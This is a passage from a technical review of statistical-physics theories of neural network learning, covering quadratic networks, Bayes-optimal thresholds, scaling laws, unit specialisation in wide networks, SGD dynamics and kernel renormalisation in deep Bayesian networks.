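Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) used this mapping in *The Nuclear Route* to find the errors of a fully trained student with k ≥ d. The teacher has k* hidden units, with k* proportional to d, and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the labels. The student minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖W‖², with λ > 0. Let E be half the expected squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. E equals the sum of the squared entries of S − S*, divided by d.

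In the limit, the trained matrix has the same errors and eigenvalues as

Ŝ = (S* + δZ − τI)₊,

where Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with entries of variance 1/d (2/d on the diagonal), and the subscript + replaces negative eigenvalues by zero. The student in effect observes the teacher's matrix through noise of strength δ and then lowers every eigenvalue by τ. With τ = 0.5, an eigenvalue of 3 becomes 2.5 and one of 0.4 becomes 0. Ridge regression would shrink eigenvalues without setting any to zero.

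The equations for the two unknowns can be rearranged into

δ² = (E + σ²/2)/(2α),

τ = λ√(k/d)/(4αr), with r = 1 − D/n,

where E is the error of Ŝ itself and D is its effective degrees of freedom, the total rate at which the entries of Ŝ follow changes in the entries of S* + δZ. The first equation contains the feedback familiar from ridge regression, since every error in S acts as additional noise. The mean squared training error is r² times the test error 2E + σ², which is also the relation found for ridge regression.

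The errors depend on the student's width k only through λ√(k/d). A student with k = 10d therefore has exactly the same errors as a student with a tenth as many weights (k = d) and a λ that is √10 times larger. The errors depend on the teacher only through the eigenvalues of S*.

Erba and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian inputs. They first replaced each matrix X with a symmetric Gaussian matrix, which is possible because Tr[XS] is a sum of many weak contributions. They then designed a message-passing algorithm whose fixed point is the minimiser and tracked it with state evolution. The training loss is convex in S, which makes the minimiser easier to control than in the committee machine.

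The loss is not convex in W, but earlier work had shown that all its local minima are global when k ≥ d. The formula therefore describes the result of gradient descent if it converges to a minimum. In simulations with d = 300 and k* = 60, averaged over 16 data sets, gradient descent closely followed the predicted curve, even where the test error was very small. A standard convex solver applied directly to S agreed with the formula at d = 50.

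### The best possible error for the same network

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, had already derived the Bayes-optimal error. Their student knows k* and the Gaussian distribution of the teacher's weights. The replica calculation again reduces learning to estimating S* from S* + δZ, but the optimal student adjusts each eigenvalue in the best possible way instead of subtracting a constant. For noiseless labels, the result is

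E = 2αδ², where δ solves 1 − 2α = (4π²/3) δ² ∫ρ(x)³ dx

and ρ is the density of the eigenvalues of S* + δZ. For a very wide teacher, this simplifies to E = 1 − 2α. That is the straight line of unpenalised linear regression with d²/2 unknowns, so a very wide target offers no structure to exploit.

Maillard and colleagues also constructed a message-passing algorithm that, in each round, keeps the eigenvectors of its noisy estimate and corrects the eigenvalues. It reached the optimal error in every case they examined, and simulations at d = 100 and 200 agreed well with the formula. They found no hard phase, although both the large committee of sign units and the single quadratic unit have one. With a single quadratic unit, d examples determine the teacher, but message passing needs about 1.13d.

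The original derivation combined the replica method with a sketch of a proof. Erba and colleagues report that Yizhou Xu and others completed the proof in 2025.

### How many examples recover the target

With noiseless labels, both students recover S* exactly once the number of examples divided by d² passes a finite threshold. The next table gives each student's threshold for teachers with Gaussian weights, along with the point beyond which only one matrix S fits the training data. The last two columns assume k ≥ d.

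| Teacher's width k* | Bayes-optimal student | Trained student, λ → 0 | Only one exact fit remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1d | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.298 |
| 0.2d | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
| 0.5d | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 |
| d or more | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

For d = 1,000 and k* = 200, the Bayes-optimal student needs 180,000 examples and the trained student needs about 256,000. Ridge regression on the products xᵢxⱼ needs 500,000 however wide the teacher is, because its penalty does not favour low rank.

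The Bayes-optimal threshold equals the number of free entries in a symmetric matrix of rank k*, about k*d − k*²/2, because each noiseless label supplies one equation. The trained student needs more examples because it isn't given the teacher's width and relies on the penalty to find a low-rank matrix. It still succeeds well before the data rule out all other exact fits. Between 256,000 and 340,000 examples, many matrices fit every label, but the teacher's has the smallest trace.

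The advantage of knowing the width is largest for narrow teachers. When k* is large but much smaller than d, the Bayes-optimal student recovers the target from k*d examples, one per teacher weight. With that many examples, the trained student still has an error of 0.89, compared with 1 without any data. Its error falls to 0.31 at 2k*d examples and reaches zero at 3k*d. Neither student learns anything from fewer than k*d/2 examples.

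With noisy labels, the threshold in the last column becomes the interpolation threshold, where the test error peaks for small λ. Unlike in ridge regression, this threshold depends on the teacher and the noise. If the labels are almost pure noise, it falls to d²/4 examples. S has about d²/2 free entries, but because it can't have negative eigenvalues, it can match only half that many random labels.

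### What gradient descent converges to

When a student has fewer than d hidden units, the rank constraint makes the problem non-convex even in S, so a formula for the global minimum is no longer enough to predict where training ends. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) therefore tracked the weights over time under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps.

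In Martin and colleagues' equations, the weights change at each moment in response to the teacher's matrix, Gaussian noise from the finite training set, and a memory term that depends on all earlier weights. To find where training ends when λ > 0, they assume that the memory term fades and the noise settles to a fixed matrix. The equations then reduce to gradient flow towards a noisy copy of S*. This flow has an explicit solution, which converges to the matrix Ŝ above, except that the student keeps only the k largest eigenvalues.

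For k ≥ d, the resulting equations agree with those of Erba and colleagues. They also agree for narrower students, as long as k is at least the rank of the matrix that a student with k = d would learn. A stronger penalty lowers this rank, and label noise raises it.

A student below this width cannot represent that matrix, and its final error depends on k. Martin and colleagues could not show directly that gradient flow then reaches the lowest loss available at width k, but they repeated the calculation with a little random noise in the training dynamics. As the noise goes to zero, the weights concentrate on global minimisers, whose errors match those predicted for gradient flow. Both calculations rest on unproved assumptions about long times, but gradient descent at d = 100 agreed closely with the predictions, even for students too narrow to reach the unconstrained minimiser. Such students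 converge more slowly. Their squared distance to the final matrix shrinks like 1/t in the training time t, compared with 1/t³ for wider students.

The calculation also gives the recovery threshold as a function of the student's width. For k* = 0.2d and λ → 0, a student of the same width as the target recovers it at α = 0.18, the Bayes-optimal threshold. The student's threshold rises to 0.256 as its width grows to about 0.44d, and adding more units does not change it further.

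Training with no penalty is different because the final error depends on the size of the initial weights until α passes the interpolation threshold. Martin and colleagues conjecture from many simulations that a student trained this way recovers the target at the smaller of α = k/d − k²/(2d²) and the interpolation threshold. For k* = 0.2d and a wide student, recovery would need α = 0.34 without a penalty but 0.256 with a vanishingly small one, which is about a quarter fewer examples. For a student only slightly wider than the teacher, training without a penalty would need slightly fewer examples than training with a small one.

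Maillard and colleagues trained students without a penalty on noiseless labels, with student and teacher both of width d/2. Gradient descent ended with about twice the Bayes-optimal error, and averaging the outputs of 64 runs from different starting weights brought the error down to the optimum. Random draws from the posterior behave in exactly this way, so the group conjectured that gradient descent samples the posterior. They drew the initial weights from the teacher's distribution, and the dependence on the size of the initial weights suggests that this choice matters. With noisy labels, the averaged runs did worse than the Bayes-optimal student.

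### How the error scales with width and data

Engineers often describe large networks by scaling laws, which give the test error as a power of the network's size or the amount of data. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026) derived such laws for the quadratic network in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*. They assumed that the i-th largest eigenvalue of S* is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ > ½, so the target has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

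The table gives the excess test error E, up to constant factors, when the labels are noisy, the penalty is weak, and n grows faster than d but more slowly than d².

| Student's width k | Error | Main effect of adding units |
|---|---|---|
| Up to (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) | k^(−(2γ−1)) | The student learns more of the target's directions |
| From there to n/d | kd/n | The student fits more label noise |
| Above n/d | n/(kd) | The fitted noise shrinks |
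| Wider still | Independent of k | None |

A student with k units can represent at most k directions, and the squares of the remaining eigenvalues add up to about k^(−(2γ−1)), which gives the first exponent. The peak at k = n/d occurs at the interpolation threshold, where the number of weights kd is comparable to n.

For example, if γ = 1, d = 400 and n = 40,000, the error (ignoring constants) falls to about 0.1 at k = 10, rises to about 1 at k = 100, and then levels off near 0.6, so the second descent doesn't make up for the overfitting. When n is smaller, between d and a power of d that depends on γ, the error of the widest networks has the same exponent as the error at the best width. When n grows faster than d², the interpolation peak disappears, and students with k > d have an error of order d²/n.

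The best width in the table is of order (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), and the error there is of order

(n/d)^(−(1 − 1/(2γ))).

No method can achieve a better exponent, provided n grows more slowly than d^(1+2γ). A wider student can reach the same exponent if λ√(k/d) is of order √n/d, because the penalty then removes the directions that consist mostly of noise. If λ√(k/d) is above the order of n/d^(3/2), the penalty is too strong and sets all the weights to zero. Pruning a lightly penalised student with k = d after training, by keeping only the largest (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) eigenvalues of S, also works. In this model, limiting the width, penalising the weights and pruning can therefore all achieve the same exponent.

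For k < d these laws are unproven replica-symmetric predictions, since the rank constraint rules out Erba and colleagues' convex argument. Girardin and colleagues also apply the equations at finite d and to eigenvalues that follow a power law, outside the limit where the original theorem holds. Their simulations at d = 400 still matched the predicted errors down to a width of one hidden unit. They do not claim that the same exponents hold for deep networks, whose targets are not quadratic and whose inputs are not Gaussian.

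## Wide networks with general activations and up to three hidden layers

A network with a quadratic activation can represent only quadratic functions, and its hidden units never specialise. In 2025 Jean Barbier, Francesco Camilli, Minh-Toan Nguyen, Mauro Pastore and Rudy Skerk removed both restrictions in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, which gives formulas for networks with general activations and one or more hidden layers. The widths are proportional to d and n is proportional to d², so the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. Here α stands for n/d², as in the quadratic case, and γ stands for k/d.

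The theory describes a Bayes-optimal student rather than the minimiser of a training loss. This student has the teacher's architecture, uses the true distributions of the teacher's weights and the label noise, and averages its predictions over the posterior. No training method can achieve a lower error on the same data, and gradient descent may end far above this limit. The theory also does not cover the effect of a penalty λ or double descent. However, its saddle-point equations have several solutions, and some of the non-optimal ones predict where training algorithms stall.

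### What d² examples can teach

With one hidden layer, the network is

f(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d), with j running from 1 to k,

where the output weights aⱼ have a mean square of 1. There are so few of them compared with the kd hidden weights that the optimal error is the same whether or not the student knows them.

Expanding σ in Hermite polynomials splits the target into parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. The linear part depends on the weights only through the vector Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, which has d entries, so order d² examples determine it completely. The quadratic part depends on the matrix Σⱼ aⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, which has about d²/2 free entries, so the student learns it gradually as α grows. The cubic part has about d³/6 coefficients, far too many to estimate separately from order d² examples. The student can learn it only by specialising to the individual vectors wⱼ, which together contain just kd numbers.

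The table shows how much of the target's variance each part carries when the output weights average zero.

| Part of the target | tanh(2z) | Rectified linear unit | How the student learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.532 | 0.250 | Completely, at any α > 0 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.080 | Gradually, without specialising |
| Cubic and higher | 0.103 | 0.011 | Only by specialising |

Without specialisation, the error for tanh(2z) stays at 0.103, or 16% of the target's variance, however large α is. For rectified linear units, it falls gradually from 0.091 towards 0.011 as α grows. All errors here exclude the label noise. The group calls this unspecialised phase universal because the error is the same for Gaussian hidden weights as for weights of +1 or −1.

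### Why the usual calculation fails

For the committee machine, the replica calculation gave equations for a few k × k overlap matrices. When k grows with d, these matrices have about as many entries as there are weights. The saddle-point method then no longer applies directly, because it reduces an integral to a single point only if the number of variables stays small while the exponent grows.

Take two copies of the network with hidden weights wᵢ and wⱼ′, and let Ωᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ′/d. The covariance of their outputs on the same input is

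Σ_ℓ c_ℓ R_ℓ, with R_ℓ = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ (Ωᵢⱼ)^ℓ,

where c_ℓ is the variance of the degree-ℓ part of σ(z) for a standard Gaussian z. The group assumes that each unit in one copy aligns with at most one unit in the other, and numbers the units so that aligned pairs lie on the diagonal of Ω. All other entries are of order 1/√d. Together they contribute at most about k·d^(−ℓ/2) to R_ℓ, which vanishes for ℓ ≥ 3. Only the diagonal then matters, and units with the same output weight a share the same overlap Q(a). A single function Q(a) thus replaces the k² overlaps in the cubic and higher parts.

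For ℓ = 2 the off-diagonal entries contribute an amount of order k/d, which does not vanish. In this case

R₂ = Tr(SS′)/d², with S = (1/√k) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ,

and S′ is the same matrix for the other copy. The next step would be to count the weights that produce a given value of R₂. In ridge regression this was easy because the overlaps were quadratic in the weights, which led to Gaussian integrals. R₂ is of fourth degree in the weights, so the integral is no longer Gaussian.

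### The matrix integral

Since R₂ is quadratic in the matrices S and S′, the group integrates over these matrices instead of the weights. The difficult part is then the distribution of S, whose entries depend on each other because they all come from the same weights. Fixing the overlaps Q(a) complicates this distribution further.

The group replaces it with a simpler one, in which each copy's S has the distribution it would have for independent Gaussian weights, and a factor exp(½τ Tr SS′) couples every pair of copies. The group chooses τ so that Tr(SS′) has the correct average for the given overlaps. Taking the limit s → 0 leaves the problem of estimating S from a noisy observation of it.

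Solving this problem requires an average over all orientations of the eigenvectors of one matrix relative to those of another. This average is the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber (HCIZ) integral,

∫ dO exp{(d/2) Tr[O A Oᵀ B]},

where O runs over all d × d orthogonal matrices, that is, all rotations and reflections. The trace is large when O lines up the eigenvectors of A with those of B. The result depends only on the eigenvalues of A and B, whose densities settle to fixed curves as d grows. For most pairs of matrices the limit is too complicated to use. When B is A plus Gaussian noise, it is explicit, and leads to the same integral over the cubed eigenvalue density as the Bayes-optimal error of the quadratic network.

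The error is then

E = c₂(R₂* − R₂) + average over a of a²[g(1) − g(Q(a))], with g(x) = Σ c_ℓ x^ℓ over ℓ ≥ 3,

where R₂* is the value of R₂ for a student that has learned the quadratic part perfectly.

For tanh, which has no quadratic part, the matrix integral drops out. If all output weights are equal and the hidden weights are Gaussian, Q is the value between 0 and 1 that maximises

(α/γ) log[1/(Δ + g(1) − g(Q))] + Q + log(1 − Q),

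where Δ is the variance of the label noise and α/γ is the number of examples per hidden weight. The first term rewards a better fit, and the others measure the entropy lost by specialising. As in large committees of sign units, the reward grows only like Q³ for small Q, so specialisation cannot begin gradually.

Solving this for tanh(2z) with k = d/2 and Δ = 0.1 gives a transition at α ≈ 1.76, or about 3.5 examples per weight. At the transition, Q jumps from 0 to about 0.83, and the error falls from 0.103 to about 0.055.

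### What remains unproved

Besides the usual replica steps, the derivation relies on four assumptions:

- On a fresh input, the outputs of the teacher and of students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian.
- The off-diagonal overlaps are negligible in the cubic and higher parts, and each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit.
- The overlaps Q(a) and R₂ concentrate on fixed values. Theorems for related Bayes-optimal problems make this plausible.
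- The simplified distribution of S gives the correct free entropy.

The group tested the first assumption at d = 300 with rectified linear units. The predicted and measured joint distributions of the teacher's and student's outputs agreed closely. Their moment generating functions differed by 1.5% on average.

The fourth assumption is the weakest. Specialisation is impossible for a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, yet it appears in the numerical solution of the equations when k is below about d. The free entropies of the correct and incorrect solutions differ by at most about 1%, so numerical error could be responsible, but the group does not rule out that the formula is only approximate when it contains a matrix integral. They conjecture that the formula is exact when it contains no matrix integral, and they have a partial proof for one hidden layer.

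Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, recovered the one-layer formula without replicas for activations with no quadratic part. They compared the posterior with and without a single hidden unit, which splits the problem into many separate problems, each with one unknown vector. This argument isn't rigorous either, but it removes the doubts about continuing s to zero.

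Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version of this theory in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*. They used separate formulas for the universal and specialised solutions, located the transition by comparing the free entropies of the two, and described their results as heuristic. The later version covers both phases with one formula and keeps correlations between the entries of S that the earlier one neglected.

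### Comparison with random features

The group tested the predicted error curves with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the posterior by treating the weights as the position of a moving particle and repeatedly giving it a new random momentum. They set d = 150 and k = 75, used Gaussian output weights, started the sampler close to the teacher's weights and averaged over ten data sets. The measured errors followed the predicted curves for both tanh(2z) and rectified linear units.

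They also trained a random-features model on the same task, with 33,750 features, about three times the network's 11,325 parameters, and chose its ridge penalty by cross-validation. Its error was higher than the network's because a model with frozen features can learn at most a quadratic approximation of the target from order d² examples.

Starting the sampler near the teacher shows how much a student can learn from the data, but no practical method could start there. The comparison therefore establishes that the examples contain information that random features cannot use, but leaves open whether training can extract it.

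The group also replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST digits, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels. A formula that uses only the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance predicted the error well, except at small α, where a few very large eigenvalues probably caused the discrepancy. The labels still came from a random network, so the experiment did not test the formula on a realistic task.

### Units specialise one after another

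Unequal output weights make specialisation start earlier. In one example, the target's output weights take the values ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 equally often. For tanh(2z) with k = d/2 and Δ = 0.1, the equations give a first transition at α ≈ 1.0, when the units with the larger output weights specialise. The other half specialise slightly above α = 5. They account for only a tenth of the target's variance, so the second drop in the error is small. With Gaussian output weights, the units specialise continuously, from strongest to weakest.

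Nguyen and Barbier worked out the consequences for scaling laws. If the squared output weights aᵢ² are rescaled to add up to k, as before, unit i becomes learnable once

(α/γ) aᵢ²/(Δ + E)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation and is about 19 for tanh(2z). Noise in the labels and the parts of the target still unlearned both raise the bar. The number of units above the threshold is the effective width k_c, and the optimal error is of order k_c d/n, as if the student were estimating k_c d weights by linear regression.

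Suppose the output weights fall off like i^(−b), with b > ½. Then k_c grows like (n/d)^(1/(2b)). The error falls like (n/d)^(−(1 − 1/(2b))) until every unit is learnable, and like 1/n after that. The quadratic network reaches the first of these two error exponents at its best width.

The effective width also helps in choosing the size of a student. Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam, a widely used variant of stochastic gradient descent, on a target with d = 200, k = 100 and b = 1. At two examples per hidden weight, a narrower student had a lower test error than one with all 100 units. According to the equations, only about 20 of the target's units can be learned from that much data, and the remaining capacity of a wider student goes to fitting noise. Students near the effective width came close to the optimal scaling with n.

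### Two hidden layers: the first layer leads

For two hidden layers, the group restricted the theory to activations without a quadratic part, such as tanh. The theory now needs three overlaps, one for each layer's weight matrix and one for the product of the two matrices. The linear part of the first activation passes a linear function of the inputs to the second layer, so the student can partly learn the product without learning either matrix.

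A first-layer unit affects the output through all the second-layer units it feeds. The sum of its outgoing weights, each multiplied by the corresponding output weight, acts as an effective output weight. These sums are Gaussian by the central limit theorem, even when the true output weights are all equal. Some first-layer units therefore always have effective output weights of larger magnitude than the rest, and those units specialise first.

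The student cannot learn the second layer until the first has begun to specialise, because the second layer's overlap enters the covariance of the outputs only when multiplied by g of the first layer's overlap. In the group's example, both layers have width d/2, Δ = 0.2, and the activation is tanh(2z) rescaled to variance 1. With equal output weights, the student learns the second layer and the product matrix together in a jump near α = 2.8, or about 3.7 examples per weight. With Gaussian output weights, the change is smooth, starting with the second-layer weights that connect the strongest units on both sides and spreading to weaker ones. Simulations at d = 200, again started at the teacher, showed the same pattern.

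Unequal output weights help less here than with one hidden layer. Nguyen and Barbier find that, whatever the output weights, no features are learnable until n is of order k₁d, where k₁ is the first layer's width. Beyond that point, the error is of order k₁d/n.

### Deeper targets need more data per weight

For three or more hidden layers, the group also removed the linear part of the activation, because otherwise each combination of consecutive layers would need its own overlap. All layers then specialise at the same α. Just above the transition, the overlap is highest in the first layer and decreases towards the output.

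With equal output weights and tanh(2z) stripped of its linear part and rescaled to variance 1, the covariance between the outputs of teacher and student is

g(Q₁) for one hidden layer, g(Q₂ g(Q₁)) for two, g(Q₃ g(Q₂ g(Q₁))) for three,

and so on. Each layer magnifies the errors of the one before. An overlap of 0.95 in the first layer, for example, gives g(0.95) ≈ 0.79, and the second layer has to work with that. When every layer has width d and Δ = 0.1, solving the equations puts the transition at about 1.6 examples per weight for one hidden layer and 2.5 for two. The two-layer student must reach overlaps above 0.99 in both layers before specialising pays off.

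The group compared the predicted errors with simulations for up to three hidden layers and calculated overlaps for up to five. The simulations used d = 50, and d = 30 for some of the three-layer points, because the sampler did not move from its starting point in larger networks. The targets were random deep networks, so these results do not mean that a deep student is at a disadvantage on a task with a simpler structure.

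### Where training stalls

When training starts from random weights, the output weights largely determine whether training finds the specialised solution. When the output weights were all equal or took four values, the group's algorithms quickly reached a plateau and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with d. The table lists the plateaus.

| Target | Algorithm | Error on the plateau |
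|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, rectified linear units | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, averaged predictions | Universal error |
| One hidden layer, rectified linear units | Adam | Twice the universal error |
| One hidden layer, tanh | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, averaged predictions | Universal error |
| One hidden layer, tanh | Adam | About the universal error |
| Two hidden layers, tanh | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, averaged predictions | 0.20: first layer specialised, second not |
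| Two hidden layers, tanh | Adam | 0.30: linear part only |

Each of these plateaus corresponds to a solution of the saddle-point equations, but none is optimal. An extension of the message-passing algorithm for quadratic networks also follows the universal error at every α. The group conjectures that no fast algorithm does better on these one-layer targets with order d² examples.

A single posterior draw usually has twice the error of the posterior average, so the factor of two means that Adam behaves as if it drew one sample from the unspecialised solutions. On a target with 100 rectified linear units, a wider Adam student with 500 units reached only 1.2 times the universal error, which is what averaging five independent draws would give. The extra width reduced the error through averaging and did not help the student specialise.

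There is no such penalty for tanh. The unspecialised student is in effect fitting a linear target with far more examples than unknowns, so a single trained network is close to the average.

With Gaussian output weights, the group saw no clear sign of an exponential barrier but considered the tests inconclusive. Nguyen and Barbier's students, trained with Adam on targets with power-law output weights, came close to the optimal error. Equal output weights may therefore be an unusually hard case, because no unit stands out enough to be learned first.

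### One pass over fresh data

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, tracked how the weights move during stochastic gradient descent, which the static theory does not describe. Each step uses one new example, the labels have no noise, and the teacher and student each have one hidden layer of the same width, with all output weights fixed at 1.

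With learning rate η, the student learns the linear part of the target after about d/η steps and the quadratic part after about d²/η. Up to this point, the overlaps between student and teacher units stay small and follow a Gaussian distribution. Two collective quantities, one for each part, are then enough to predict the test error. This description fails when the student specialises, because some overlaps separate from the rest and grow towards 1.

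The time until this happens depends on r, the lowest degree above 2 in the Hermite expansion of the activation. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for rectified linear units. On the plateau, an overlap ω between a student unit and a teacher unit grows at a rate proportional to

η ω^(r−1)/(kd).

The smaller the overlap, the slower its growth. Each student unit starts with k chances to resemble some teacher unit, and its largest overlap is of order √(log k/k), about 0.1 for k = 1,000. Growing from there to a sizeable value takes about k^(1+r/2)/η steps, up to logarithms. Noise from individual examples also limits how large η can be. With the largest safe learning rate, the number of steps, and hence of examples, is of order

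k^r/(log k)^(r−2).

For k = d = 1,000, ignoring constants, this is about 140 examples per weight for tanh and 20,000 for rectified linear units. The Bayes-optimal student needs only a few examples per weight. These training times are long but polynomial in k. The exponential times in the previous experiments occurred with a fixed training set of order d² examples, whereas here the amount of data grows with the length of training.

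In simulations with up to k = d = 560 and a fixed learning rate of 0.1, specialisation began when the noise-free formula predicted. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what they call quadratic shielding. Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, the same gradients that it used to learn them quickly correct any random disturbance to them. Less noise then affects the slow growth of the overlaps, which permits a learning rate about 75 times higher for rectified linear units. This estimate assumes that the weights stay exactly consistent with the parts already learned, but gradient descent keeps them only approximately consistent.

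The activation also affects whether the student reaches the right solution. Beyond its linear part, the expansion of the rectified linear unit contains only even terms, so a student unit gains as much at first from pointing opposite to a teacher unit as from pointing along it. Some units settle with the wrong sign, and with fixed output weights the student never learns the target perfectly. Students with tanh units eventually align correctly. How these times change when training reuses examples, as it usually does on small data sets, is an open question. In narrow networks, reuse can make learning much faster.

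### Does the theory apply to large language models?

*Statistical physics of deep learning* argues that the interpolation regime is relevant to large language models, because training uses computing power most efficiently when the numbers of parameters and training tokens (pieces of text) increase in equal proportion. Typical sizes are 10¹⁰ to 10¹². These models also contain fully connected layers of the kind the theory describes, alongside attention layers.

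Scaling parameters and training tokens in equal proportion keeps their ratio constant, but the ratio need not be one. Chinchilla, the 2022 language model that popularised this rule, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The theory allows any constant ratio, so the rule is a good reason to prefer the theory to limits in which the number of examples per weight shrinks to zero. The rule gives no reason to expect the same thresholds in language models, because neighbouring tokens are not independent examples and predicting one of many thousands of possible tokens is different from predicting a single number.

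The training procedure matters too. Zhou and colleagues point out that language models see most of their data only once or twice, which is closer to the setting they study than to a Bayes-optimal student. In their model, 20 fresh examples per weight would not be enough for a wide tanh network to specialise, because the number needed per weight grows almost in proportion to the width. Language models clearly learn more than a linear or quadratic approximation of their task, most likely because language has strong, unequal features that training can pick up one at a time, whereas a random teacher's units all matter equally.

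## Deep networks trained on about as many examples as they have neurons

The wide networks of the last two sections learned from about as many examples as they had weights. Here the number of examples n grows only in proportion to the width k and the input dimension d, so there are on the order of d weights per example. In this section α stands for n/k, and L for the number of hidden layers, all of width k. Most of the calculations hold the training set fixed instead of averaging over it, so they need no replicas and apply to real images.

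The trained network is a random draw from a posterior whose density is proportional to a Gaussian prior on the weights times exp(−β × squared-error loss). Here β multiplies only the loss, whereas in the ridge regression section it also multiplies the penalty on large weights. In the zero-temperature limit (β → ∞), the posterior therefore covers all weights that fit the training set exactly, but still favours small ones.

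### The infinite-width limit

Suppose first that the width goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed. Before training, the output is a sum of many small random contributions, so the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance K(x, x′), the kernel, measures how similarly the network responds to two inputs. It can be computed layer by layer. If u and v are Gaussian variables with the variances and covariance from one layer, the next layer's kernel is c E[σ(u)σ(v)], where c is the prior variance of the weights. For rectified linear units with c = 2 and two inputs at right angles, each with K(x, x) = 1, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.49 after two.

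Learning the labels y then amounts to kernel ridge regression. On a new input x, the posterior mean and variance of the output are

κᵀ(K + I/β)⁻¹y and κ₀ − κᵀ(K + I/β)⁻¹κ,

where K is now the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, κ contains the values between x and the training inputs, and κ₀ = K(x, x). The expected squared error of one random draw is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance. The labels do not affect the kernel, so an infinitely wide network of this kind learns no features. Gradient descent without noise leads to a different fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

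### Deep linear networks

At finite width the kernel is random, because it is an average over only k units. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) worked out the consequences for networks with σ(z) = z. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but its output depends on a product of weight matrices, so the training loss is not convex.

They can integrate over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, because the weights are Gaussian. Let K_ℓ be the kernel matrix that layer ℓ produces for one particular choice of weights, with all prior variances equal to 1. For any fixed vector t, the ratio of tᵀK_ℓt to tᵀK_{ℓ−1}t is an average of k squared standard Gaussians, and its distribution doesn't depend on t or the lower layers. Each layer therefore contributes one random factor q, and the infinite-width kernel is multiplied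 by all L factors.

Before training, q is close to 1, with a standard deviation of √(2/k). Moving it elsewhere lowers the prior probability by a factor exponential in k, but the n labels can favour another value by a factor exponential in n. If n is much smaller than k, the prior wins and q stays at 1. If n and k are comparable, q settles at a compromise far outside its usual range. At zero temperature all layers have the same q, which solves

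1 − q = α(1 − r/q^L), with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

The number r compares the labels with what the infinitely wide network would expect. Labels drawn from that network's prior have r close to 1. Labels that are small, or that vary mainly along the kernel's strongest directions, have a smaller r. With one hidden layer, the solution is

q = ½[1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αr)].

For r = 0.25 and one layer, q is 0.93 at α = 0.1, 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.30 at α = 4. Adding layers has a similar effect to narrowing the network. At α = 1, the total factor q^L is 0.50 for one layer, 0.40 for two and 0.28 for ten, and it approaches r as the depth grows.

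At zero temperature, the factor q^L cancels from the mean prediction, κᵀK⁻¹y, because it multiplies both κ and K, but it still multiplies the variance. Narrower or deeper networks therefore do better than wide, shallow ones if r is below 1 and worse if r is above 1, but only because their predictions vary less or more around the same mean. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes this difference and gives the infinite-width prediction. Li and Sompolinsky also note that the error changes steadily with width, so these networks show no double descent in model size. For independent Gaussian inputs, the error still diverges at n = d, as in unpenalised linear regression.

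### Nonlinear networks

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, found the same rescaling in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They replace sums of one hidden unit's responses over all training examples with Gaussian variables of the same variance. A central limit theorem for correlated variables supports this step if the inputs are not too strongly correlated. The formula for q then stays the same, except that r uses the nonlinear network's kernel. They conjecture that the formula is exact for activations with mean zero.

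Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action*, tested the one-layer theory on MNIST and CIFAR10. They trained networks by gradient descent with added noise, which samples the posterior if it runs long enough. The predicted test errors closely matched the measured ones across temperatures, widths and penalties, apart from small deviations in narrow networks. A stronger penalty on the output weights always lowered the test error, as the theory predicts, because it reduces the variance. On CIFAR10 the test error was lowest at a temperature above zero, so fitting the training data perfectly was not the best choice.

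For deeper networks Pacelli and colleagues had only an approximate theory. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, simplified it by assuming that the kernels of a nonlinear network fluctuate in the same way as those of a linear one. The L factors then minimise

Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ − log q_ℓ) + (1/k) log det(I + βQK) + (1/k) yᵀ(I/β + QK)⁻¹y,

where Q is the product of the factors and K is the infinite-width kernel of the full network. Physicists call this expression an effective action. The first sum comes from the prior and keeps each factor near 1. The other two terms measure how well a Gaussian model with kernel QK explains the labels. However many weights the network has, only L numbers remain to be found.

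### How well the approximation works

Baglioni and colleagues compared this theory with posterior samples from networks with up to about ten hidden layers. The table shows agreement as either the share of the infinite-width theory's squared relative error that the new theory removes or the mismatch that remains.

| Network | Data | Agreement on test error |
|---|---|---|
| Error-function units, 200 per layer | MNIST (0 or 1), CIFAR10 (car or plane) and Gaussian inputs | 95% of the infinite-width error removed |
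| Rectified linear units, 200 per layer | Same three data sets | 97% removed |
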